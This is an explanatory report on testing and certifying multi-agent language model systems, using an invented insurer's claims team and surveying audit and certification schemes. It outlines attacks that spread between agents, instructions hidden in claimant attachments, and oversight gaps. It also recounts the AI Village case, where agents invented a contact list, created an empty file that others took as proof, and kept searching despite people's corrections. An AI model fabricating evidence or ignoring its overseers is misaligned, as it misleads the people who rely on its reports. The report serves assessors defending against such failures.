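# Testing and certifying the robustness of multi-agent language model systems

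## Why a system of agents must be assessed as a whole

A multi-agent language model system is software in which several AI agents, each running on a large language model, divide a job and pass work to one another. Firms use or are trying out such systems to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. To certify one, a body other than the developer would examine it against a published standard and formally state that it meets that standard. No standard written for multi-agent systems appears to be in force as of December 2026, so assessors must borrow methods from IT audit, product certification and a research literature that is mostly less than two years old. Applying these methods is difficult because agents that each behave well alone can still fail when they work together.

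### The basic terms, on one insurance claim

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools: it plans a step, acts, observes the result and continues. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, do not count a system without this loop as an agent. A chatbot answers and then waits for the user, whereas an agent checks what its action did and changes its approach if something went wrong (Gradient Institute, *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*).

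An invented insurer will serve as the example throughout. Its claims team has four agents:

- The orchestrator takes in each claim, assigns the work and combines the results.
- The records agent reads customer and policy records.
- The assessment agent works out what the policy pays and orders the payment.
- The correspondence agent sends email to customers, repairers and other outsiders.

A customer reports a burst pipe. The orchestrator asks the records agent for the policy, gives the policy and the repair invoice to the assessment agent, and has the correspondence agent write to the customer with the outcome. A handoff is any point where one agent passes a task, a message or authority to another. The orchestrator in this invented team is an agent, though an ordinary program can do the same job.

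A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared records, joint decisions or delegated actions. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of these systems, points out that the number of underlying models does not matter. The four agents at the invented insurer would still be four agents if they all ran on the same model. A single agent that drafts, criticises and revises a plan is not a multi-agent system.

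Robustness is how well a system keeps to its required behaviour when inputs are faulty, components fail or other parties misbehave. The invented team might receive an unreadable invoice, find that a policy database has stopped responding, or deal with a claimant who hides instructions to the agents in an attachment. A robust team would still pay the right amount to the right person, or stop and ask a member of staff. Investigators then work from the trace, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, approvals and results in one run.

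### Tests, evaluations, audits, assurance and certificates

People use these terms loosely, and a supplier's "independently tested" can mean many different things. The definitions of testing, audit and certification below follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the international standards bodies use. The term "assurance engagement" comes from accountancy, where IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets the rules for assurance on anything other than historical financial accounts. The table's definition of evaluation, the usual word among AI developers, follows Reid and colleagues.

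| Activity | Who does it | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The developer, a customer or an independent body | A characteristic of the system, such as the share of sample claims it paid correctly |
| Evaluation | Usually the developer or the organisation that deploys the system | Whether the system is fit for its purpose, at launch and afterwards |
| Audit | The developer, a customer or an independent body | How far the system meets requirements that someone fixed beforehand |
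| Assurance engagement | A practitioner bound by independence rules, often an accountant | A written conclusion for people who must rely on the system but do not run it |
| Certificate | Only a body independent of the supplier and with no interest as a user | A formal statement that the system has met the stated requirements |

A test can show that the invented team paid 97% of sample claims correctly, but deciding whether that is good enough takes a requirement and someone to judge the result against it. It also matters who judges. If the insurer hires and directs a consultant to audit its own team, ISO/IEC still class the audit as first-party work, as if the insurer had done it itself. A supplier's own statement that its product conforms is called a "declaration". A certificate must come from an independent body, and even then it carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own.

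Assurance, in the broad sense, is any activity that gives others justified confidence in a stated claim about a system. Accountants offer two levels of it, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came up that suggests the claim is materially wrong. A reader who mistakes limited assurance for reasonable assurance will trust the system more than the evidence justifies.

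### Why separate passes do not add up

In *Beyond Component Testing*, a mapping study of 262 papers, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that failures in agent systems often arise in the coordination between planner, memory, tools, users and other agents, which evidence about components does not cover. Classical software testing, as they describe it, combines that evidence with integration tests over a limited set of interactions and treats the total as evidence about the system. An assessor who tested only the members of the invented team would give the records agent a few hundred lookups, the assessment agent a few hundred invoices and so on, and would sign off the team when all four passed, without testing how they work together.

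Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate plain-text summary that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent makes its usual assumptions that the traveller is an executive and is leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Because the summary was accurate and the assumptions are usually correct, a test of either agent alone could easily miss the problem. If the handoff had used a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would have seen two blank fields and asked for the missing information.

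Attackers can exploit the same kind of gap. Yang and colleagues list harmless prompt fragments that become harmful when combined, truthful reports that lead a group of agents to a false belief, and hostile text that passes through several honest specialist agents until it reaches one with a privileged tool. Interaction between agents can worsen an existing weakness or create a failure that doesn't occur in any agent alone. To tell which has happened, testers need to compare runs with and without the link between the agents.

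Tests of single agents are still useful because a bad component will probably make the system fail, but good components don't guarantee a good system. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain of three agents, a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

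### The proof, in its smallest case

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that that inference is logically invalid, using a simple model. A system has a set of capabilities, such as reading a database or sending a message. Each rule in the model grants a new capability to anyone who has all the capabilities the rule requires. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by starting with A, adding the result of every rule whose requirements are met, and repeating until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

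The theorem holds that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and one example is enough to prove it. Spera's uses bare letters. Dressed in the invented insurer's clothes, it has three capabilities and one rule:

- *r*: read customer records
- *e*: send email outside the company
- *f*: leak customer records to outsiders, which is forbidden
- the rule: *r* and *e* together give *f*

The proof then takes three steps.

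1. The records agent holds {*r*}. The rule also needs *e*, so it does not fire, and cl({*r*}) = {*r*}. The records agent is safe.
2. The correspondence agent holds {*e*}. The rule also needs *r*, so cl({*e*}) = {*e*}. The correspondence agent is safe.
3. Together they hold {*r*, *e*}. The rule fires, and cl({*r*, *e*}) = {*r*, *e*, *f*}. The pair is unsafe.

Separate checks fail here because the rule requires two capabilities together. If every rule needed only one capability, one member of the pair could reach alone anything the two could reach together, and separate checks would catch it. The example is as small as possible because it needs two different safe capabilities and a third thing for them to reach.

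An assessor who has examined both agents and found no problem in either therefore has no guarantee that the team will keep customer records inside the company. Testing each agent more thoroughly does not help, because steps 1 and 2 already assume that the component checks are perfect. Spera's contribution is to put this point in a form that applies to agents and to work out what an assessor could do about it. Spera does not present the mathematics as new. Logicians have known similar results since the 1970s, and security engineers have worried for decades about users who combine permissions that are harmless on their own.

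The remedy is to check the team's pooled capabilities. Spera shows that a team whose members are each safe is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a "minimal unsafe set", a combination that is dangerous but becomes harmless if any one capability is removed. For the invented insurer, {*r*, *e*} is such a set. Someone compiles a list of these sets once, then compares each proposed team against it. The comparison is quick, but compiling the list may be slow. Although any single combination is easy to check, the number of possible combinations doubles with every capability added, and the list itself can become very long. The list is also only as good as the rules behind it, which a person has to think of.

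### What the proof leaves open

The model describes what a team could do, but an assessor also needs to know what it is likely to do. At the invented insurer, a leak occurs only if customer details pass from the records agent into a message that the correspondence agent sends. A filter on outgoing mail could block the leak without changing either agent's permissions, but the basic three-part model does not include filters. The model also implies that removing an agent can never make a safe team unsafe. That is true of capabilities, but a real team that loses the agent that checks payments may well become more dangerous.

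The proof also does not show how often real systems fail in this way. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use contained at least one joint dependency, a step that needed two or more capabilities at once (47.4% in one benchmark, 36.5% in the other). This shows that the "and" rules on which the proof depends are common in practice, but it is not a rate of safety failures, because most such steps are presumably harmless. In Spera's running example, a travel assistant needs both the flight search and the hotel search before it can find the best combined price. The figure also rests partly on an automatic labelling rule, which human annotators checked on a tenth of the sample, and a planned replication on two further datasets was still pending when the paper came out.

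There is little direct evidence on failures in multi-agent systems, and nobody yet has a base rate reliable enough to give an insurer. Reid and colleagues cite one empirical study in which roughly a third of failures in these systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as an agent withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. That figure does not measure how likely any particular system is to fail. Public incident databases mostly record harms that have already made the news, and companies have good reason to keep less visible failures private to protect their reputations.

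### The agent-system evaluation gap

Agents that each pass their own evaluation can still fail as a system in deployment, because of behaviour that arises between them. When Gradient Institute published an earlier report on the problem, its chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, said, "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." The follow-up by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, calls the problem an "agent-system evaluation gap". These failures often need several rounds of interaction to appear, spread and grow, so a test with a single question and answer will generally miss them.

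Reid and colleagues propose closing the gap by testing the assembled system. The assessor puts all the agents in a controlled environment, with their live configuration and surrounding infrastructure, and lets them interact over many rounds. Testing begins with few agents and a short list of permitted actions, and becomes more realistic as confidence in the controls grows. For the hypothetical insurer, this means running claims from first report to final email, with the real handoffs in between.

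It is less clear how many organisations need this today. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found in mid-2026 that systems designed to coordinate several agents were rare. Most organisations with more than one agent had not connected them. Most commonly, staff used agents internally for work that a person or program could check, such as code or research, or firms put tightly restricted agents in front of customers. Some customer-facing systems had a router agent that passed each query to a specialist, but usually only one agent was active at a time and it received the whole original request, which left little room for misunderstanding. The main exception was coding tools, which already started teams of worker agents under an orchestrator. Agents belonging to different employees could also interact by accident through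 a shared document, calendar or codebase.

These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms, and no count supports "rare". The same report lists a ServiceNow product whose orchestrator coordinates specialist agents across departments, so vendors were selling systems of a kind that the firms consulted had mostly not yet built. The findings also describe only one moment in a fast-moving market. They are probably most useful as a guide to where an assessor would start, which is with systems that one organisation runs from end to end. Such systems are the first of three tiers into which Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how far the agents share common governance.

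### Why the whole is hard to test

The gap remains because the assembled system is hard to test. Reid and colleagues give three main reasons why.

The number of possible states grows very fast with the number of agents. If each agent at the invented insurer could be in only ten different situations, four agents would have 10,000 joint situations and five would have 100,000. Real agents work with free text and long histories, so they have too many joint situations to list. Any test can therefore cover only a sample, and the assessor has to argue that the sample was well chosen.

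Runs also differ by chance. From the same starting point, the invented team might settle a claim correctly once and wrongly the next time. This is because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and one different word early on can change every later step. In classical testing, a repeated test should give the same or a predictably equivalent result. Mirto and colleagues conclude that assessors of agents must instead describe how much variation is acceptable. This takes repeated runs, each of which costs money.

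Agents adapt to one another and to whatever other agents have left in shared files and memory, so a system tested in its first week may behave differently by its sixth. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit AI Digest, were organising an event when one of them, running on OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find, and each lost more than eight hours of work before a human ended the search. Using models from more than one company was not enough to prevent this. A short test that began with empty folders and fresh memory would probably have missed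 the later stages of the failure.

Researchers have mostly responded by simplifying their tests. Existing benchmarks use small simulations, and Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between what these measure before deployment and what happens after it. Many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe in advance. Organisations usually get approval by simplifying the system, restricting the agents to a set of actions that someone can list.

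## What existing audit and certification schemes cover

A risk assessor who has to approve a group of agents today must work with schemes designed for other purposes. Accountants report on the controls of companies that run services for others. Certification bodies check how an organisation manages AI. A startup certifies agents, the European Union regulates high-risk AI systems, and the US government is adapting its catalogue of security controls. The hypothetical insurer could hold several of the resulting documents even if no one had watched its four agents settle a claim together.

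| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who issues the result | Does anyone test the running system? | Provisions on several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A supplier's controls over a system that the supplier describes | A licensed accounting firm | The auditor tests the controls, not the agents' behaviour | None specific |
| ISAE 3000 engagement | Any claim for which suitable criteria exist | An assurance practitioner, usually an accountant | Depends on the claim | None; the criteria must come from elsewhere |
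| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body, under the rules in ISO/IEC 42006 | No | None specific |
| STAR for AI listing | A supplier's controls, against a published list | The supplier, or an outside certifier at the higher level | No, unless the supplier also holds AIUC-1 | No test of agents together |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the company's controls around it | AIUC, on an auditor's evidence | Yes, by simulated attack every quarter | Controls for agent-to-agent protocols, from April 2026 |
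| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A high-risk AI system | Usually the provider, by its own declaration | The provider must test it | Resilience to errors that arise from interaction with other systems |
| NIST control overlays | The security controls of an information system | Nobody; the overlays are guidance | Left to whoever applies them | A proposed multi-agent overlay, with no draft yet |

### SOC 2 reports and ISAE 3000 engagements

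A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls at a company that runs a service for other companies, such as a cloud host or a software vendor. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and licensed independent accountants apply them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked in practice. According to Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits*, the auditors question staff, observe the work, inspect records and repeat some controls themselves. The result is an opinion, not a certificate, although suppliers often advertise it as "SOC 2 certified", and readers are expected to check the exceptions in the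 report.

Suppose a vendor ran the invented claims team for the insurer, with a rule that a member of staff must approve every payment above a set limit. The auditor could sample large payments from the past six months and look for the approvals. If they were all there, that would be good evidence that the control worked, but it would not show that the amounts were right or that the assessment agent had received the whole policy from the records agent. The processing integrity criteria are the most relevant to these questions, because they concern whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Even under these criteria, the auditor examines the vendor's controls over accuracy and does not normally test the agents on a few hundred claims.

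Mondaq describes SOC 2 as technology-agnostic, and auditors routinely apply it to AI-enabled systems. An accountant could therefore report on a multi-agent system under the existing criteria, but would have no particular reason under those criteria to look at handoffs between agents. What the report covers also depends on how the vendor describes its system. A report on a vendor's business product covers only that product, not the consumer version that staff may be using on their own accounts. Similarly, a vendor might describe the four agents as a single "claims application", and a reader would not learn that there were handoffs to ask about.

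The AICPA is revising both sets of SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that a draft of the new trust services criteria is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and KPMG expects the final version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) covers a separate proposal on how a supplier must describe its system. The description criteria have had less attention but may matter more for multi-agent systems. If they required suppliers to list their agents, each agent's permissions and the handoffs between them, the next assessor could learn the structure of such a system from its SOC 2 report.

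Any scheme that builds on SOC 2 inherits its current problems. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, warns in the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* that "fast and easy" may come at the expense of quality and objectivity. The article links this concern to the rise of vendors that sell tools for producing the reports. Examining a multi-agent system takes slower and less familiar work than an ordinary SOC 2 examination, so pressure to finish quickly would probably do more harm.

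ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for assurance engagements, sets out how a practitioner accepts an engagement, gathers evidence and reports. It is the most flexible of the schemes here because it sets no requirements for the thing under examination. The practitioner must first find "suitable criteria", which have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An accountant could in principle examine whether the invented team pays what the policy provides and keeps customer records inside the company, and could run the assembled system to check. But somebody would have to specify what counts as a correct payment, which insurance claims to include and how often the payments must be correct, precisely enough that two practitioners would reach much the same answer.

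### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify to it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as impact assessments, the data behind AI systems, responsible use and the stages of a system's life. The organisation decides which controls apply to it and has to justify any it leaves out.

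A certification body then audits the organisation and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for these bodies, such as what auditors must know, to the general rules for certifying management systems. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ANAB does this in the United States, and the audit firm Schellman says it was the first certifier ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

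The certificate covers how the organisation works. If the invented insurer held one, an auditor would have confirmed that it has a process for checking its AI systems before launch and that staff follow it. The standard leaves the choice of tests largely to the organisation. The insurer could plausibly satisfy the auditor by testing each of its four agents separately, recording four passes and reviewing them every year. Its records agent and correspondence agent could still leak customer data together, as in Spera's small proof.

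The certificate still has some value to someone who assesses the system. A certified insurer should be able to say who is responsible for the claims team, what changed since the last launch and where the old test results are. An assessor can check these facts quickly if a working process produces them, but may otherwise spend weeks reconstructing them. ISO/IEC 42006 is also a useful precedent, because the standards bodies saw that a standard for AI management needed a second standard on who is competent to audit it. Nobody appears to have written anything similar for people who test groups of agents.

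### STAR for AI and the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, runs a public registry called STAR in which suppliers disclose their security controls to customers. STAR for AI extends the registry to AI services. It uses the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 243 control objectives in 18 subject areas that the alliance published in July 2025. At the lower level, suppliers publish their own answers to a questionnaire about those controls. The higher level requires a certificate from an outside body, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001.

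In July 2026 the alliance also began to recognise AIUC-1, the agent standard discussed next. *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that suppliers with that certificate can now show a trustmark for AI agents on their listing. The registry can therefore hold a supplier's own answers to a questionnaire, a certificate for its management system and the results of simulated attacks on its agent. Procurement teams like having these in one place, but a buyer who sees only that a vendor is "on STAR" learns very little. The registry would mainly be a convenient place to publish a future multi-agent certificate.

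### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that works on insurance for AI agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, data privacy, accountability and effects on society. Lagonsin writes that certification involves quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and an annual review of the company's operational, legal and technical controls. Stanford, MIT, MITRE, Google Cloud, Cisco and others have made technical contributions to the consortium behind the standard. Schellman was the first firm authorised to audit against it. According to an unsigned online guide, *AIUC-1*, the accredited auditor gathers the evidence and AIUC issues the certificate, which raises questions about independence.

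AIUC-1 is the closest of these schemes to what a multi-agent standard would need, because someone other than the supplier attacks the working agent on a regular schedule. The consortium revises the standard every quarter, so a certificate means little without the version it refers to. According to the guide, the theme of the update for the second quarter of 2026 is "Strengthening MCP security, agent permissions & third-party risk". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting agents to tools and data. The April revision also added agent-to-agent protocols, which standardize how one agent finds another, addresses it and gives it a task.

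At the invented insurer, such controls would let the records agent check that a request really came from the orchestrator and that the orchestrator was entitled to make it. The records agent could then reject requests from an outsider who managed to send messages on the internal network. This matters because agents tend to act on whatever instructions reach them. But the controls protect the channel, and several of the failures described so far can occur even when the channel is secure. In the flight-booking example by Reid and colleagues, the chatbot was genuine and had permission to ask for a booking, so these controls would have let its incomplete summary through. They would also let through a leak between the records agent and the correspondence agent, since both are authenticated and each would be doing what it is permitted to do.

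The certificate also depends on what the company submits for assessment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an AIUC-1 assessment begins with scoping, and organisations with several agents typically start with the highest-risk agent systems. This is sensible on a limited budget, but it does not settle whether the invented insurer has one system to certify or four.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 that has already launched, but the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reports that it is in a pilot phase, with full launch expected in early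 2027. An assessor who wants to use it in December 2026 would have to join the pilot.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only text in the table that makes robustness a legal duty. A provider of a high-risk AI system must design it to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also covers deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data or feeding the model inputs designed to mislead it.

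The Act's wording on interaction with other systems fits agents well, although its definition of an AI system does not mention agents. If one provider supplied all four of the invented insurer's agents as a product, a regulator could reasonably treat them as one AI system, and failures in the handoffs would count as faults within it. If the agents came from four companies, each provider could say that the other three agents were part of its system's surroundings. The duty would still apply, but it would be harder to say who had failed to meet it.

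The duty applies only to high-risk systems. In insurance, the Act lists only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, so a team that handles burst pipes would probably not be covered. For most of the uses on the Act's list, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration of conformity. An outside body, which the Act calls a notified body, is involved only for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as certain medical devices. The provider must test its system, and Article 9 requires it to set the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand, but the Act lets the provider decide what those thresholds are.

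Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been drafting them, including prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity (the "pr" marks a draft). Once the European Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. The drafts deal with AI systems in general, so even when they are finished, an assessor would still have to work out what robustness means when one agent hands work to another.

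The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were delayed. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 15 is useful to a voluntary scheme mainly because lawyers and regulators will come to know its wording.

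### NIST's control overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies must use and many companies use voluntarily. An overlay is a ready-made selection of these controls for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline.

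On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the language of US agencies (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Documents issued since then use "SI" for ordinary AI systems, and the term does not imply that they surpass human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still write "AI". The overlay project changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, so finding material on it may require searching under both names.

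NIST has so far only proposed a control overlay for multi-agent systems. Its August concept paper (NIST, 2025) listed single-agent and multi-agent systems among the intended subjects. In January 2026 NIST added an annotated outline, marked as a discussion draft, for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the multi-agent overlay among five "proposed use cases", and no draft of it appears to have come out by early December. Digital Health Insights reported that NIST had expected to publish a first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The project is therefore about a year late.

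NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is a newer federal document that defines agent systems broadly enough to include several sub-agents and the software that orchestrates them. Its ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and they cover what to do when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. An assessor could use its advice on monitoring and keeping evidence, but the document is not an overlay, and nobody can certify a claims team against it.

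A finished multi-agent overlay would be valuable because some familiar controls work differently when agents hold the permissions. Under separation of duties, for example, one employee can read customer records and another can write to outsiders. Auditors generally approve of this because a leak would then require both to agree to it. The invented insurer has divided the same permissions between two agents, but those agents message each other all day as part of the job, so the division gives much less protection. An auditor working from the existing catalogue could easily count it as a strength.

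Even so, an overlay would leave a lot out, because NIST limits the series to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. For example, a payment that is wrong because two agents misunderstood each other would probably not count as a security failure. NIST also issues no certificates, so another body would have to turn the overlay into a pass-or-fail assessment for suppliers.

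### Extending a scheme or writing a new one

None of the schemes examines the assembled group of agents as a whole, including its handoffs, shared records and pooled permissions. Article 15 comes closest in its wording and AIUC-1 in its practice. None clearly requires Spera's check for dangerous combinations of permissions. Red-teaming covers attackers, but a lost message or an unresponsive policy database can do as much damage, and no scheme here sets out a series of such faults for testing a group of agents. The schemes also have no common pass mark. An insurer whose team of agents settles 97% of sample claims correctly could not learn from these documents whether that is enough, or how many runs the figure should be based on.

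The main argument for extending an existing scheme is that the people and institutions are already in place. Accounting firms have trained staff, professional discipline and clients who read their reports. Accreditation bodies know how to supervise certifiers, and buyers know where to look for the results. Audit firms also commonly combine schemes. Several sell SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 work as a single engagement, and the AICPA's pilot with AIUC goes a step further. Anyone creating a new standard would have to build all of this while the systems it describes are still rare outside coding tools, according to Reid and colleagues, and would be setting requirements for designs that may not last two years.

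However, an extended scheme tends to certify the same kind of thing as the original. Adding ten controls to ISO/IEC 42001 would still produce a certificate about an organisation's management, and adding ten to AIUC-1 could still produce one about an agent. Customers who already trust the badge would assume that it covered the new risks. Auditors who are good at inspecting approvals and policies may also have no experience of running a simulated claims department for a thousand cases and working out why failures cluster on certain days.

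These arguments apply to different parts of a standard, which suggests treating the parts separately. New technical criteria are probably needed for how to describe the group, which tests to run on it as a whole and what results to accept, but existing schemes can be used to apply them and report the results. An accountant could report against the criteria under ISAE 3000 once they were suitable, AIUC could adopt them as a module named on the certificate, and STAR could list the outcome. NIST's overlay, if it is published, could supply the security controls. ISO/IEC 42001 could stay as it is and serve as supporting evidence. A body that wanted to certify the system itself as a product could work under ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for product certifiers.

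This plan depends on one organisation being answerable for the whole group. Under SOC 2 that is the service organisation, under ISO/IEC 42001 the certified company, and under the AI Act the provider. The invented insurer easily meets this condition because it controls all four agents. But if its correspondence agent began negotiating repair prices with a garage's agent, neither company could open the other's records or rerun the other's half of the conversation. Extending the existing schemes would not solve that problem, and the case for a new standard would become much stronger.

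## Defining the system and the conditions a certificate covers

Before testing, the assessor and the organisation that runs the agents have to agree on what the certificate will cover and write it down in a scope statement. The statement describes the system (its agents, models, tools and connections) and its operating envelope, which is the set of tasks, permissions, limits and surroundings within which the certified claims should hold. If the statement is vague, a customer who receives a wrong payment will struggle to find out whether the certificate covered that payment.

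A short scope can be enough for a certificate about management. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the accounting firm Sensiba, gives a sample scope in which a fictional company certifies its management of "the Debra AI Agent solution", including how it deploys, monitors and improves its models. The sample leaves out whether Debra is one agent or several and whether it can spend money, both of which an assessor of a multi-agent system needs to know.

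### The invented claims team in full

The invented insurer sells home insurance and uses its claims team for small water-damage claims. The work has four stages. The orchestrator handles intake, the records agent checks the policy, and the assessment agent handles both assessment and payment.

Suppose a customer uploads a claim form and a $1,400 repair invoice for a burst pipe. The orchestrator opens a claim file, which all four agents can read and write to, and asks the records agent what the policy covers. The records agent finds that the policy was in force and that the customer pays the first $250 of any claim. The assessment agent subtracts the $250 from the invoice and orders a payment of $1,150. The payment service, an ordinary program, sends the money, and the correspondence agent emails the customer.

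Payments up to $2,000 go out automatically. The payment service holds larger payments until a claims handler on the insurer's staff approves them. The limit applies to the total for each claim, because otherwise the assessment agent could settle a $3,600 claim with two automatic payments of $1,800. The payment service enforces the limit in ordinary code, so a language model that misreads its instructions can't override it. But the handler relies on what the agents have put in the claim file, so a wrong summary could lead to a wrong approval.

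### Eight dimensions of a multi-agent system

In a Johns Hopkins-led review, Yang and colleagues describe how a multi-agent system is arranged along eight "configuration dimensions". They use the dimensions to explain why the same attack can spread further in one system than in another, but the dimensions also work well as a checklist for a scope statement.

Communication topology describes which agents can message each other. Common shapes are a chain, a ring, a tree and a star. The shape affects how far a bad message can travel and which agents it must pass through, so the insurer should record every permitted link and its direction. The invented team is a star with the orchestrator in the middle, except that the records agent and the correspondence agent also message each other directly about names and addresses. An assessor should check that extra link first for a leak of customer records.

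Protocol semantics covers how agents exchange information and how much context survives each exchange. Agents may send free text, forms with fixed fields or messages in a formal agent-to-agent protocol. Yang and colleagues warn that a run can become unsafe even when every exchange is valid on its own, for example because a summary drops a fact's source or the authority behind it. A claimant might write that "your colleague already approved the full amount", and the correspondence agent might file this as "full amount approved". The assessment agent could not then tell a claimant's assertion from a handler's decision. For each handoff, the insurer should record the message format and the details that every message must keep, such as the source of each fact.

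Principal composition means which agents take part, their roles and how independent they are. The review uses "principal" for a participant that others can address separately. Agents that share a model, a prompt or a source of evidence may make the same mistakes. All four agents in the invented team run on the same model, so if the orchestrator rereads an assessment and agrees with it, that is only weak evidence that the amount is right.

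The coordination mechanism is how agents reach a joint decision, for instance by debate, vote or through an orchestrator. The assessor needs to know who or what makes the final decision, and what happens when answers conflict or fail to arrive. In the invented team, the assessment agent sets the amount. The orchestrator can ask it to reconsider once, and any remaining disagreement then goes to a claims handler.

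Under state architecture, the insurer records where the system stores information, who can read or change it and how long it lasts. It should also record whether staff can trace and repair conclusions that agents drew from a bad entry. In the AI Village case, an empty file in shared storage helped a false belief persist for days. The invented team's agents share only the claim file and keep no memory of past claims, so an error in one claim should not spread to the next.

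The membership and trust conditions cover which agents may join and what the others will accept from them. The invented team has a closed membership, so the same four agents handle every claim. They ignore instructions from any agent outside the team.

Authority placement concerns who holds tool permissions, credentials, budgets and the right to delegate. An agent may also be able to influence the use of authority it does not hold. The correspondence agent cannot order a payment, but it can write to the claim file that the assessment agent reads before ordering one. The insurer should therefore record each agent's own permissions and those it could lead other agents to use. The assessor can use the same record for Spera's check of the team's pooled capabilities.

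Oversight architecture describes who can watch a run and how much of it they see. A monitor that follows one agent may miss a problem that spans several, but one that sees everything concentrates a lot of sensitive data and control in one place. A defence can support claims only about the interactions it can observe, so the invented insurer should also record which interactions are not monitored. It logs every message and tool call between agents, but not the phone calls between handlers and customers.

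These dimensions often change together. Giving the insurer's agents a long-term memory would change the state architecture and also create new ways for one agent to influence another. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to vary one dimension at a time where they can, and to report the coupled changes where they can't. An assessor should treat any difference between the test system and the live one the same way.

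### Versions, permissions and limits

The eight dimensions could all stay the same while the insurer replaced every prompt in the system. A more detailed list of parts comes from AIUC's reply to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC suggests that the boundary of an agent assessment may include:

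- models and their versions, prompts, policies and guardrails
- memory, stored data and the sources from which agents retrieve information
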